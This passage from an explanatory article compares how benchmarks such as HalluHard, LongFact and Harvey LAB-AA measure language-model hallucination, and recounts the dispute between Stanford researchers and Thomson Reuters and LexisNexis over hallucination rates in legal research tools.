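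HalluHard's questions are also much harder than those of earlier tests. LongFact mostly covers topics that are well documented online, and it checks whether any source supports a claim, not whether a particular source does. The GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, while GPT-5's rate on HalluHard is 64.8%. The two benchmarks differ in subject, criterion and judge, so their published rates cannot show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

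Later turns add errors because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the three subjects with citations but fell in programming, where follow-up questions tended to narrow the task.

The format also affects how often models decline to answer. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as little-known artworks and nonexistent papers, and the models declined far more often than in the long conversations. They were also more likely to decline when the subject was invented than when it was real but obscure. A benchmark built on invented names could therefore make a model look more cautious than a benchmark built on obscure real names.

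More reasoning does not always lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Leaderboards often list a model under a single name, but the reasoning setting alone can change its rate by more than 20 points.

### The dispute over legal research tools

HalluHard takes most of its legal questions from an earlier study of commercial research tools, whose definition of hallucination became part of a public dispute. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) tested AI products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. These products search a legal database before answering, and their makers had advertised them as avoiding hallucinations.

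The researchers judged each answer on whether it was correct and whether its citations supported it. An answer counted as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source for a statement the source did not support. Refusals and answers without supporting citations counted as incomplete. LexisNexis had promised linked legal citations free of hallucinations. A company could keep that promise in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real document, but an answer would still count as hallucinated under this definition if the documents it cited did not support it.

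The first version of the study, a preprint from May 2024, tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and found that each hallucinated in about 17% of its answers. Thomson Reuters and others objected that Practical Law, a library of guides for practising lawyers, was the wrong product for questions about case law, and that the study should have tested the company's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research instead. The researchers replied that the company had denied them access to that product. Thomson Reuters then provided it, and the researchers ran their questions again. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in 33% of its answers, about twice the rate of the other two.

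Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy, and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. LexisNexis also said its internal data showed a much lower hallucination rate. These objections have some force, because a deliberately difficult set of questions does not estimate how often a lawyer will meet an error in daily work. But the companies' tests were private, so outsiders could not check the questions or the criterion used.

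The hallucination rate also depends on whether the denominator includes incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete answers raises the rate to about 21% for Lexis+ AI and more than 40% for Ask Practical Law AI.

On HalluHard's legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search has a hallucination rate of 33.0%, almost the same as Westlaw's. The two rates can't be compared, because Claude's is a share of claims and Westlaw's is a share of whole answers, and different judges scored them.

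Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a newer legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis built with the legal software company Harvey, counts hallucinations differently. A panel of three judges grades a model's work on 120 legal tasks. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a "material" hallucination, so the score depends on which errors the judges consider material.
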